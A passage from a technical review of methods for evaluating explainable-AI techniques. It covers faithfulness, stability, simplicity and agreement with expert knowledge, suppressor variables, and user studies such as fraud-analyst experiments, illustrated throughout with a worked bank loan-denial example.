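**Linear models** allow every kind of test, but the evaluator has to choose the right output. A logistic regression adds its features' effects in log-odds and then converts the total into a probability. In the loan model, the delinquency and the inquiries do not interact in log-odds, but they do in probability. Removing the delinquency alone lowers the applicant's default probability by 0.35, and removing the inquiries alone lowers it by 0.24, but removing both lowers it by 0.85. A single-feature test that is fair to Shapley values in log-odds may therefore be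 unfair to them in probabilities.

Tree ensembles, such as random forests and XGBoost, change their output in steps. If the nearest threshold for income is £30,000 and the applicant earns £31,500, noise of up to £1,000 has no effect. The evaluator should therefore match the noise to the spread of the column. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the steps, where it does not exist, so gradient-based methods do not apply. The output of a tree also does not show when a row is impossible. If a tree splits the delinquency column at 0.5, it treats the average of 0.2 as no delinquency, whereas a linear model adds a fifth of the usual effect.

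**Neural networks** provide gradients and parameters. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Julius Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) uses the parameters to test explanations. As Picard and colleagues describe it, the test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones step by step and generates the explanation again. A related test trains the network on random labels. If the explanation stays much the same, it depends on the input rather than on what the network has learned. Some popular methods failed these tests.

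An explanation can pass parameter randomisation and still be wrong, because any method that uses the model's outputs is likely to change when the outputs do. The test is most useful for catching methods that mainly reflect the input. In tabular data, a feature's units could cause this problem. A method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value may rank an income of 30,000 first with almost any weights, because the number is so large. Putting all the features on a common scale before the test removes this effect.

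Tree ensembles have no layers of weights to randomise, so an evaluator can instead shuffle the labels and retrain the ensemble. Pereira and colleagues left randomisation tests out of their benchmark because they consider the tests more useful for deep learning.

### Foundation models for tables

Tree ensembles were long the usual choice for tabular data, but *TabICLv2* (2026) reports that neural networks now match or surpass them on tables with up to 100,000 rows. The leading networks are foundation models, which are pretrained on many datasets. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that a version of the company's own model ranks first among 89 methods on TabArena, a standard benchmark. Conventional networks tuned to each dataset still do best on very large tables and on tests where models predict later cases from earlier ones. Both conditions are common in lending, so many banks may have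 good reason to keep their older models for now.

A foundation model receives the bank's past applications and their outcomes, called the context, together with the new application, and returns a prediction in one pass. Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *TICDA* that the model's parameters do not change. This affects how much computation several tests require and what their results mean.

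Queries can take a lot of computation because every prediction requires a pass over the whole context, and the work grows with the square of the number of rows (*Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, 2026). To reduce this work, *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues, 2024) processes many altered rows at once. By its formula for the first TabPFN, running the 16 loan profiles together on a context of 1,000 rows takes about a sixteenth of the computation needed to run them separately. Prior Labs also lets users store the calculations for the context, so that later queries take well under a second.

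Retraining, however, becomes easy. Rundel and colleagues remove a column from both the context and the new application, and a single pass gives the prediction of a model that never had that column. This makes it practical to test every column in turn, or to calculate Shapley values with exact retraining. But the result describes a different predictor from the one used to deny the applicant. If short histories and many inquiries always occur together, the prediction may hardly change when the inquiries column is removed, even if the original prediction depended on it.

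Olsen and Christensen describe another option, keeping the context and marking the removed feature as missing in the new application. TabPFN can handle missing values, so the evaluator does not have to invent a replacement. This assumes that a missing value means only that the value is unknown. If income is missing mostly for self-employed applicants in the bank's data, the model may treat a missing income as evidence of self-employment, and the test would then add information instead of removing it.

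Some systems give a table row to a language model as text. *TabSHAP* (2026) tests explanations of such a system by deleting fields, both name and value, from the text in order of importance, starting with the most important, and tracking the probability of the original prediction. Deletion requires neither reference values nor one-hot columns, but dependent fields can still reveal the deleted value. For example, a text without "past delinquency: yes" may still contain "months since last delinquency: 5".

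Parameter randomisation is poorly suited to foundation models. The parameters contain a general ability to learn from tables, while the information about this bank's borrowers is in the context. Randomising the parameters would destroy that ability, so a change in the explanation would not show that the original explanation depended on the bank's data. Shuffling the outcomes among the past applications is a better test because it removes the link between the features and default but leaves the network intact. It takes one new pass over the context. If the explanation for the denied applicant stays nearly the same, it does not reflect what the model learned from the bank's records.

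## Testing stability, simplicity and agreement with reality

Many published scores come from tests simpler than removing features or shuffling records. These tests compare explanations with one another, measure their length or the time they take, or check them against expert knowledge. Most need little access to the model, which makes them convenient but also lets worthless explanations pass.

### Repeated runs on the same input

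To test repeatability, the evaluator explains the same prediction several times and compares the whole explanations, the feature weights, the order of the features or only the top few features. Velmurugan and colleagues consider this the most fundamental test of consistency, because a method that gives different explanations for the same applicant is unlikely to treat similar applicants consistently. The test works with any data, model or form of explanation, but it is informative only if the explanation method involves randomness.

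Suppose the bank estimates Shapley values from a few random orders of switching instead of all 24. The delinquency and the inquiries always receive 3 and 2.5, but in each order the whole joint effect of utilisation and credit history, which is 4, is credited to one of the two. A notice with two reasons then differs from the one based on exact values 38% of the time with five random orders, and about 1% of the time with 100.

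A developer can get a perfect score without the extra computation by fixing the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws. Every run then repeats the same draws and therefore the same errors, so the evaluator should use a new seed for each run. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a related test that varies a method's settings and compares the explanations. The evaluator can find out how many samples are enough by increasing the number step by step until the explanations stop changing.

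### Small changes to the input

To test stability, the evaluator changes the input slightly, explains the new prediction and measures how much the explanation has changed. Pinto and Paquette call stability a prerequisite for faithfulness because an unstable explanation is unlikely to reflect the model's internal state. This is true only where the model's own behaviour is stable under small input changes. If a tree model has a threshold at an income of £30,000, a faithful explanation may have to differ between incomes of £29,900 and £30,100.

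We can see this difficulty in the loan model by removing each of the applicant's four problems in turn, recalculating the Shapley values against the reference applicant, who has none of them, and adding up the absolute changes.

| Problem removed | Change in the Shapley values | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 4 | 4 |
| Credit history | 4 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

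The explanation changes exactly as much as the score does, so its average change of 3.4 and largest change of 4 come from the model, not from a fault in the explanation. A bank that sends everyone the same two reasons scores 0 on both measures, the best possible result. Dividing every attribution by ten also makes an explanation look ten times as stable, unless the evaluator first puts all explanations on a common scale.

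One remedy is to use only input changes that leave the model's prediction the same, but this is not always enough. Suppose a model's score is the higher of two risk ratings, A and B. An applicant with ratings of 3.0 and 2.9 gets the same score as one with 2.9 and 3.0, but the score depends on A for the first applicant and on B for the second. A very narrow LIME fit correctly gives A and B coefficients of 1 and 0 for the first applicant, and 0 and 1 for the second. The evaluator therefore has to check both that the scores match and that the model responds to each feature in the same way for both inputs.

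Evaluators usually average the changes over many inputs, but some report the worst case. A bank needs the worst case, because a good average can hide a few applicants whose reasons change for no good cause. However, the worst case can only get worse as the evaluator tries more nearby inputs, and a thorough search is likely to cross thresholds where the model itself changes. Evaluators should therefore test all methods on the same inputs and check whether the model also changed in the worst cases.

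Velmurugan and colleagues add that stability results depend heavily on the data, model and method, so scores from a general benchmark may be of little use to a bank.

### Different explanations for different inputs

The usual score for separability is the share of cases, or pairs of cases, whose explanations differ. The score is valid only if the inputs differ in something that affects the model's output for those cases.

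Because utilisation and credit history affect the loan score only together, the 16 profiles have only eight different sets of Shapley values. For these same correct explanations, an evaluator would report 90% when measuring the share of profile pairs with different explanations, but 25% when measuring the share of profiles with a unique explanation.

Velmurugan and colleagues exempt rules, feature sets and feature profiles from this test. Rules are meant to cover many cases, and giving each profile a unique feature set may be impossible, since four features form only six different pairs and the bank has 16 profiles to explain.

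The next table adds a worthless explanation that repeats the applicant's feature values as attributions. The changes are for the denied applicant and are given as a share of the explanation's total.

| Explanation | Repeated runs agree | Average change | Largest change | Pairs with different explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | Always | 0.36 | 0.42 | 90% |
| The same two reasons for everyone | Always | 0 | 0 | 0% |
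| The applicant's own values | Always | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% |

A separability test detects when the bank sends everyone the same notice, but the copied values do at least as well as the Shapley values in every column. The copied values contain no information about the model, so a method that does well on all three tests still needs to be tested for faithfulness.

### Models that make the same predictions

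Researchers disagree about whether two models that make the same predictions should receive the same explanations. Velmurugan and colleagues include this requirement, synonymity, among their criteria. They argue that an explanation should reflect the phenomenon that both models have captured rather than a characteristic of one model. The test uses two models that were trained on the same data and make similar predictions, and it measures how similar their explanations are for the same input. Velmurugan and colleagues warn that training a second model may be impractical in a real application.

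Dembinsky and colleagues reject the requirement because models can reach the same prediction by different reasoning. Suppose the bank records past delinquencies in two columns, one from its own files and one from a credit bureau, and they always agree in its data. Model A uses the bank's column and model B uses the bureau's, but they make the same decision for every applicant in the data. Shapley values with a fixed reference assign 3 to the bank's column and 0 to the bureau's for model A, and the reverse for model B. Both explanations are correct, but they fail the test because they differ.

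SHAP passes if it fills in absent features with values consistent with the present ones, because it then gives the two columns equal values for both models. To do this, it credits a column that the model ignores. This matters when the columns disagree for a new applicant, for example because the bureau wrongly reports a delinquency. That error adds 3 to the score under model B and nothing under model A, so only an applicant assessed by model B would benefit from correcting it.

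The objection is convincing when the models agree only on the available data. If two models agree on every possible input, including combinations that never occur, the requirement is reasonable for methods meant to describe how outputs depend on inputs. For example, the bank could store its loan formula as a table of 16 scores. A method that explained the table and the formula differently would be describing how the bank had stored its model. Explanations of internal workings should still differ between the table and the formula.

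The level of detail can also affect the result. If a notice names "past delinquency" without saying which column it came from, the reasons are the same for both models. But a method can pass at any level of detail without examining either model, for example by ranking features by their correlation with default in the bank's records.

Despite their objection, Dembinsky and colleagues keep such tests in their catalogue and note that the tests' value depends on the context. One version checks whether a counterfactual found for one model also changes another model's decision. Another makes small changes to the model's weights and counts how many counterfactuals still work. An applicant who spends a year paying down a credit card has good reason to want advice that still works after the bank retrains its model. These tests measure how durable the advice is, not whether it describes the current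 model.

### Size, entropy and computing time

Evaluators measure simplicity by counting the features above a threshold, the conditions in a rule or the words in a text. Some use the size of the compressed file, and others calculate entropy, which is low when a few features have most of the importance. A rule with three conditions is not necessarily simpler than an attribution with four numbers, and Velmurugan and colleagues point out that different forms of explanation may need different measures. They also point out that none of these measures is easy to apply to a partial dependence plot.

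Entropy also depends on the reference applicant. The Shapley values computed against the spotless reference applicant are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, and their entropy is 1.37, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four features. When the reference is the approved applicant who differs only in having low utilisation, utilisation receives 4 and the other features receive 0, so the entropy is 0. Both explanations are correct, so entropy is informative only when it compares explanations that use the same reference and are about equally faithful. Similar faithfulness is necessary because an explanation that always gives all the importance to the delinquency would also score 0.

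Under one measure in Dembinsky and colleagues' catalogue, length counts against an explanation only beyond a set limit. This suits a notice with fixed space. If the bank has room for four reasons, it gains little by giving only two, and the shorter notice may leave out what the applicant needs.

Computing time is easier to define, but the evaluator has to decide which steps to time. A method that first trains its own random forest looks fast if the evaluator doesn't time the training. For a fair comparison, the hardware and settings have to be the same for every method, and the methods have to be similarly accurate. A notice written in advance takes no computing time, and in the sampling example above, using five random orders takes a twentieth of the time of using 100 but gives the wrong reasons far more often.

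### Neighbourhoods and representative cases

LIME and similar methods generate artificial inputs. The evaluator tests whether these are realistic by comparing them with the training data, either directly or through the feature weights the method assigns to each. The test applies only to methods that generate such inputs. For a local method, the fairest comparison is with real applicants similar to the one whose result is being explained, because inputs generated around one applicant should not resemble the whole dataset.

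Using only realistic inputs can make it harder to learn what the model does. Suppose again that the bank's applicants have a short history exactly when they have many inquiries. If a method uses only real applicants as its neighbourhood, its inputs are perfectly realistic, but the two features never vary separately, so a linear fit cannot identify which one the model uses. The method could attribute the whole effect to the wrong feature and still get a perfect realism score, because the test examines the inputs rather than the explanation.

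Explanation completeness can also be tested with prototypes, or representative cases. The evaluator explains a few prototypes and measures the average distance between their explanations and those of the other cases. A small distance suggests that the prototypes' explanations cover most of the model's behaviour. The only study in Velmurugan and colleagues' review to use this test applied it to text and chose prototypes by similarity of meaning, which has no obvious equivalent for tables. For data with several variables over time, the prototypes could represent typical sequences, typical values of one variable or some combination.

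The choice of prototypes can greatly change the score. If the prototypes in the loan model are the spotless applicant and the denied applicant, and each of the 16 profiles is matched with the prototype whose explanation is closer, the Shapley values have an average distance of 2.4. Adding a third prototype, who has only the delinquency and the inquiries, lowers the average to 1.5, although no explanation has changed. A bank that gives everyone the same reasons again gets the best possible score, because the distance is then 0.

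### Equal quality across groups

A test of subgroup fairness can use any other criterion. Velmurugan and colleagues give the example of comparing the average simplicity of explanations across racial groups.

A gap in scores between groups is evidence of unfair explanations only if correct explanations would score equally well for all groups. Suppose younger applicants more often combine high utilisation with a short history. Correct explanations for these applicants will have more non-zero attributions and so look more complex, even if the method works equally well for everyone. Faithfulness is a better basis for comparison than length, and comparing applicants with similar profiles removes some of the remaining difference.

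Explanations may also score equally across groups without being good. Reasons drawn at random are equally bad for every group, so the evaluator should report each group's score as well as the difference.

### Agreement with experts and known facts

Some evaluations check whether an explanation identifies the features that matter in the real world. The correct features come either from experts or from simple data whose structure the evaluator knows. Velmurugan and colleagues call this criterion realism and consider it inappropriate for evaluation in an application.

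When an explanation disagrees with reality, either the model or the explanation may be wrong. The comparison therefore tests the model only if the evaluator already knows that the explanation is faithful.

Agreement is also ambiguous. Suppose the bank's model relies on postcodes, but the explanation wrongly names a past delinquency. A loan officer would find that reason convincing and trust a model they shouldn't. A method could even get a perfect score by returning the officers' checklist for every applicant. Dembinsky and colleagues report a similar weakness in image tests based on human annotations, where highlighting the centre of each picture can score well.

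Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge becomes useful once the evaluator has tested faithfulness separately. Pinto and Paquette treat a faithful but implausible explanation as evidence of a problem with the model, which may have picked up noise in its training data. Their example is an explanation that a student is disengaged because they did well on a problem. But an expert may also reject a correct explanation, because a model may use real statistical patterns that people do not yet know about, as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) note in *Explainable AI needs formalization*.

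### Features the model needs that do not predict the outcome

Haufe and colleagues also describe a case in which the model is sound, the explanation describes it accurately, and the feature it names still has nothing to do with the outcome. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is unrelated to age, but blood pressure also rises with age. Let x₁ be how far a patient's reading is above a reference level, and x₂ the part of this that is due to age. In simplified form,

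x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

model = x₁ − x₂ = signal

Here the signal is the effect of the disease and the noise is the effect of age. If a patient's reading is 30 above the reference level and age accounts for 20, the model returns 10. If another patient has the same reading but age accounts for all 30, the model returns 0. The model needs x₂ to tell these patients apart, even though x₂ alone gives no information about who has the disease. A feature that improves predictions without being predictive on its own is called a suppressor variable.

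With a reference of 0 for both features, the first patient's Shapley values are 30 for x₁ and −20 for x₂. A doctor might wrongly conclude that the patient's age is evidence against the disease.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for the explanations that popular methods produce on a simple classification problem with two features and correlated noise. Most of the methods give the suppressor non-zero importance. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, SHAP, counterfactuals and partial dependence plots among the methods that do this, although for Shapley values the result can depend on how the method treats absent features.

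Transparent models have the same problem. In the version with correlated noise, the best linear model gives the suppressor a weight |c| × s₁/s₂ times the size of the informative feature's weight, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative feature and the suppressor. The two weights have opposite signs if the correlation is positive. If c is 0.8 and s₁ is twice s₂, the suppressor's weight is 1.6 times the size of the informative feature's.

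Haufe and colleagues propose the statistical association property, which requires that any feature a method gives non-zero importance be statistically associated with the outcome the model was trained to predict. They consider this necessary for using explanations to check models and data, make scientific discoveries, and find out what to change in the world. Without this property, a doctor who sees age ranked highly may reject a sound model. An auditor who sees a non-zero weight on a protected attribute may conclude that a hiring model discriminates, when the model may be using the attribute to remove its influence from another feature.

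They also argue that faithfulness tests cannot detect the problem. Removing x₂ makes the model's predictions worse, so a perturbation test gives an explanation a higher score for naming x₂.

### Whether an explanation should report a suppressor

This is a fair warning about what people infer from an explanation, but an explanation of the model still has to report x₂. If someone enters the wrong date of birth for the first patient and x₂ becomes 0, the output rises from 10 to 30. Haufe and colleagues point out that a real change in x₂ would not change the output, because x₁ would change with it. That is true of ageing, but an error in the records changes x₂ alone. A patient who wants to know whether such an error affected the result needs to know that the model uses age.

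Haufe and colleagues also accept that a developer who wants to remove unused features needs a list of all the features the model uses. If the list omitted x₂, the developer might delete it and ruin the model.

The two requirements cannot both hold for the blood pressure model. Haufe and colleagues quote an established axiom called sensitivity, which states that a feature must receive non-zero importance if an input and its reference differ only in that feature and the model gives them different outputs. The first patient and a reference patient with the same x₁ but an x₂ of 0 differ only in x₂, and the model's outputs for them are 10 and 30. x₂ must therefore receive some importance under sensitivity but none under the statistical association property. Haufe and colleagues regard such axioms as useful sanity checks that do not establish whether an explanation is correct or fit for its purpose.

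The association property can also rule out features that carry information about the outcome. Suppose a payment is fraudulent exactly when the card and the shop are in different countries. There are only two countries, equally common among cards and among shops, and the card's country is independent of the shop's. Neither feature alone is associated with fraud, so a method with the property would have to give both zero importance, although together they determine whether a payment is fraudulent.

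Conversely, a method can have the property and still credit a feature that the model does not use. Haufe and colleagues recommend methods based on Pattern, which relates a linear model's output to one feature at a time. Pattern correctly gives x₂ a score of zero in the blood pressure example, because the output is unrelated to age. But if a model used only the bank's column for past delinquencies, Pattern would also credit the duplicate column from the credit bureau, because the duplicate is just as strongly associated with the output. The bank therefore could not use Pattern alone to select the reasons in a denial notice.

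The disagreement therefore comes from applying two different criteria. Naming x₂ satisfies internal correctness but misleads anyone who wants to learn about the disease. An explanation can meet both criteria by stating the feature's role, for example "age, used to adjust the blood pressure reading". To find features that may need such a note, an evaluator can check whether each highly ranked feature is associated with the outcome in the data. A feature with no association may be a suppressor, or it may matter only in combination with others, as in the fraud example.

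No one knows how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the problem in simulations with several methods, but says the effect is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. It recommends simulations with realistic data from the relevant field. A bank, for example, could generate artificial applicants with a known suppressor, train its usual type of model on them, and see whether its loan officers draw the wrong conclusion from the explanations.

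## Testing whether explanations are useful

To find out whether an explanation helps loan officers, an evaluator has to watch them use it. An explanation can score well on faithfulness, stability and brevity without improving any of their decisions.

The evaluator also has to define usefulness for a particular user, task and outcome. The table gives some examples for the bank.

| User | Task | Possible outcomes to measure |
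|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Decide whether to overrule the model | Correct decisions, model errors caught, time per case |
| Applicant | Check the bank's records for mistakes | Mistakes found, successful appeals |
| Developer | Find a fault in the model | Faults found, time taken |

Whether a test finds an explanation useful can depend on the outcome it measures. For example, a notice that names the delinquency and the inquiries may help the denied applicant find a mistake in either record, but correcting only one record does not reverse the denial. The notice would therefore do well if the test counted mistakes found and badly if it counted successful appeals.

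### Agreement and appropriate reliance

Explanations often make people more willing to accept a model's output, which helps only when the output is right. Researchers therefore measure appropriate reliance, which means accepting the output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 of a model's decisions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without explanations, the officer accepts 70% of the right decisions and 70% of the wrong ones. Persuasive explanations that don't help the officer tell right decisions from wrong ones raise both rates to 90%.

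| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong decisions overruled | 6 | 2 |
| Final decisions that are correct | 62 | 74 |

Accuracy rises by 12 percentage points, although the officer catches fewer errors. If a missed error costs the bank five times as much as wrongly overruling the model, the total cost rises from 94 units to 98. Evaluators should therefore report results separately for right and wrong outputs.

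*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether written explanations help people rely appropriately on AI advice. Participants accepted correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode incorrect advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 percentage points for one way of presenting the advice and 3.8 for another. The gain came from accepting more correct advice, and the paper warns against reading it as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

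Explanations written to persuade may be worse than none. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 participants who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones, but this analysis was exploratory.

### Designing an experiment with the intended users

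A bank that wants to know whether explanations help its loan officers could proceed as follows.

1. Choose the main outcome and the smallest improvement that would justify the cost of providing explanations.
2. Recruit officers who review the model's decisions as part of their job.
3. Draw real past applications that these officers have not seen, with the same mix of good and bad risks that they normally face.
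4. Give the officers the choices and time limits they have at work, and weight each error by what it would cost the bank.
5. Assign the applications at random to three arms. In the first, officers see the application data alone. In the second they also see the model's output, and in the third they see the data, the output and an explanation.
6. Add a placebo arm in which the explanation consists of randomly chosen features.
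7. Vary the order of the arms between officers, so that practice or fatigue does not favour one of them.
8. Settle the number of cases and the analysis before starting.

The third step is harder for lending than for most tasks. The bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan, so it does not know which of its past denials were mistakes. It can use approved applications, or denied ones in which it later found an error in the records, but neither group is typical of the cases that officers review.

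The number of cases matters because the effects are often small. The bank would need about 900 decisions per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if decisions by the same officer tended to be similar.

The second arm is the one that evaluators most often leave out. Without it, they can measure only the combined effect of the output and the explanation:

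combined effect = effect of seeing the output + further effect of the explanation

Suppose officers are right 70% of the time with the data alone, 80% when they also see the model's output, and 80% when they see the output and an explanation. If researchers left out the condition with the output but no explanation, they would find a gain of 10 points and credit it to the explanation, even though it added nothing.

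Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, find this flaw in a well-known study from 2018. Five anaesthesiologists tried to anticipate low blood oxygen during surgery, either unaided or with a model's prediction and a SHAP explanation. The study gave good evidence that the prediction and explanation together helped, but none about what the explanation contributed.

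### Two experiments on fraud review

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) included all three arms. Three professional fraud analysts decided whether to accept or decline real payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model, a type of random forest, was uncertain about these payments, and half of them were fraudulent. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest contributions according to LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for tree models.

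| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 |

Seeing the score lowered the analysts' accuracy by 11 points, which was significant at the 10% level that Jesus and colleagues had chosen (p = 0.08). Accuracy was higher with each kind of explanation than with the score alone, but none of these gains was significant. The analysts saw the explanations last, so practice may account for part of the apparent gains.

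Without the middle arm, SHAP explanations would have seemed to lower accuracy by 2.3 points and save 14 seconds per decision compared with the data alone. But in that arm, the score alone lowered accuracy by more than 2.3 points and saved 15 seconds, so the time saving came from the score, and SHAP may have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same retailer, model and analysts, but made it more like the analysts' real work. Fraud made up 15% of the payments, as it did in practice, and the analysts could escalate a doubtful payment to a senior colleague. The experiment had seven arms of 500 payments each. Two were placebos, one with random features and one with irrelevant details such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

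They also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost revenue called percent dollar regret:

PDR = Σ (cost weight × value of each wrongly decided payment) / Σ ((1 + λ) × value of each legitimate payment)

The cost weight is α for approving a fraudulent payment and β + δλ for blocking a legitimate one, where β is the chance of losing the sale, δ is the chance of losing the customer, and λ is the customer's expected future business as a multiple of the current payment. For example, if α is 3, β is 0.5, δ is 0.2 and λ is 1, approving a fraudulent payment of $100 costs $300 and blocking a legitimate payment of $100 costs $70. Accuracy would count each as one error, whatever the amount.

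| What the analysts saw | Regret (low is good) | Accuracy | Seconds per decision | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 | 1.6% |

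Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that the score or any of the explanations reduced regret. Random features did at least as well as the real explanations, so nothing suggests that the content of the explanations helped. The score saved 28 seconds per decision, but including a real explanation added 6 to 16 seconds back.

The choice of outcome also matters. In the table, LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have picked the most expensive option. Accuracy is a weak measure here because approving every payment would have been right about 85% of the time.

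In the first experiment, the score made decisions less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy. In the second, which used realistic conditions, the score did not reduce accuracy and the explanations brought no benefit. The contrast is smaller than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. They write that the earlier study found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that gain as not significant.

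Both experiments used the same three analysts, who completed the stages in the same order. The results are stronger evidence against a large benefit for these analysts than against a small one, and other analysts might use the explanations differently.

### Simplified tasks and ratings

Because professionals' time is expensive, many evaluators test explanations on laypeople with simpler tasks, or ask users which explanation they prefer. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) checked whether these shortcuts produce the same results as testing explanations on real decisions.

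Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, along with explanations from a simulated AI. The AI judged whether each meal's fat content exceeded a given percentage, and it was right 75% of the time. The explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. In the simplified task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, another 102 people judged the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's help.

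| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified task: correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Simplified task: participants who preferred this type | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: participants who preferred this type | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The simplified task wrongly predicted which explanations participants would prefer in the real task, and it missed the most important difference, how often people caught the AI's errors. Ratings in the real task were also misleading, because participants preferred and trusted the ingredient lists but caught fewer errors with them. The fraud analysts likewise rated TreeInterpreter the most favourably of the three methods, although they were least accurate with it.

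Explanations helped in the meal experiment. Accuracy was 46% without the AI, 68% with only its answers and 74% with answers and explanations. The gain from adding explanations was significant (p = 0.02), but just 19 people saw only the answers. Even with explanations, people were no more accurate than the AI alone.

Buçinca and colleagues think that attention explains the difference between the tasks. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can ignore it when judging a meal. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as people had in the simplified task. Thinking aloud had apparently made them examine the explanations more closely.

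A similar problem may affect experiments that reveal information in stages. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses this design to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of its explanation within one decision, which requires fewer participants than separate arms. But Buçinca and colleagues report from an earlier experiment that committing to an answer before seeing the AI's can itself improve people's final decisions. A bank whose officers normally see everything at once should therefore use separate arms.

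A simplified task is a reasonable substitute for the real one if the real task also forces people to study the explanation. For example, an auditor who has to work out how a model treats different applicants does much the same thing as someone predicting its outputs. Participants also need the knowledge that real users would have, and the relative seriousness of different errors should be similar in both tasks. An evaluator can test the substitute by running both tasks on a small scale with the same explanations and seeing whether the same explanation performs best in both.

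Failure on a simplified task is more informative than success. If people misunderstand an explanation when they have nothing else to do, busy loan officers are unlikely to understand it. Success on a simplified task may not carry over to real work, partly because people can predict a simple model's output from its parameters without knowing what the model is for, as Pinto and Paquette point out.

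### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The best current estimate of how much explanations help comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles on classification tasks. It makes both comparisons that the three-arm design separates. People who had AI support with explanations did better than people with no support (4,589 participants), but the gain from explanations over AI support alone was small (7,706 participants).

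Even the small gain may be an overestimate, because studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger improvements. The type of explanation made no significant difference across studies. A bank therefore has little reason to expect that switching from feature attributions to counterfactuals or examples will by itself improve its officers' decisions.

Averages may hide conditions under which explanations work. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI, looking at whether participants found out the correct answer after each case. They measured synergy, which is how much better or worse the person and the AI perform together than the better of the two performs alone, as a difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g).

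| Studies with explanations | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback on the correct answer | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Feedback on the correct answer | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback might help people learn when the reasons in an explanation indicate a good prediction. But the positive estimate is uncertain, and none of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies may be responsible. The negative figure compares people who had explanations with whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI, rather than with people who saw the AI's output without an explanation, so it does not mean that explanations made decisions worse.

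A bank would find it hard to give loan officers feedback as they work, since a loan may take years to go bad. It could instead train them on old applications with known outcomes, and test whether explanations help them more after the training.

Usefulness also depends on what the user already knows. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether an AI's solutions to problems were correct. Those who could not solve a problem themselves judged more accurately with explanations than with the solution alone. Those who knew the answer immediately were most accurate when they saw only the solution. An experiment that mixes novices and experts could find no average effect even though explanations help one group and hinder the other.

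Many evaluations are too weak to detect any of this. *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts* (Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, 2025) surveys 42 evaluations with medical professionals, published from 2018 to 2023. In 24 of them, the professionals gave opinions about explanations without making a decision about a patient. Sixteen assessed an explanation method without comparing it with anything, and the survey's breakdown of reported effects lists only two that compared explanations with the AI's output alone. Half of the 42 reported a positive effect, although 29 included no statistical test and none was preregistered.

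### Sokol and Vogt's criticism of user studies

Better experiments would fix some of these weaknesses, but Sokol and Vogt (2024) argue in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* that researchers also expect too much from user studies. Researchers often reuse questionable protocols or invent new ones, so their results conflict and are hard to compare. Results from one setting may not hold in another, and a study of a complete system cannot show which part succeeded or failed.

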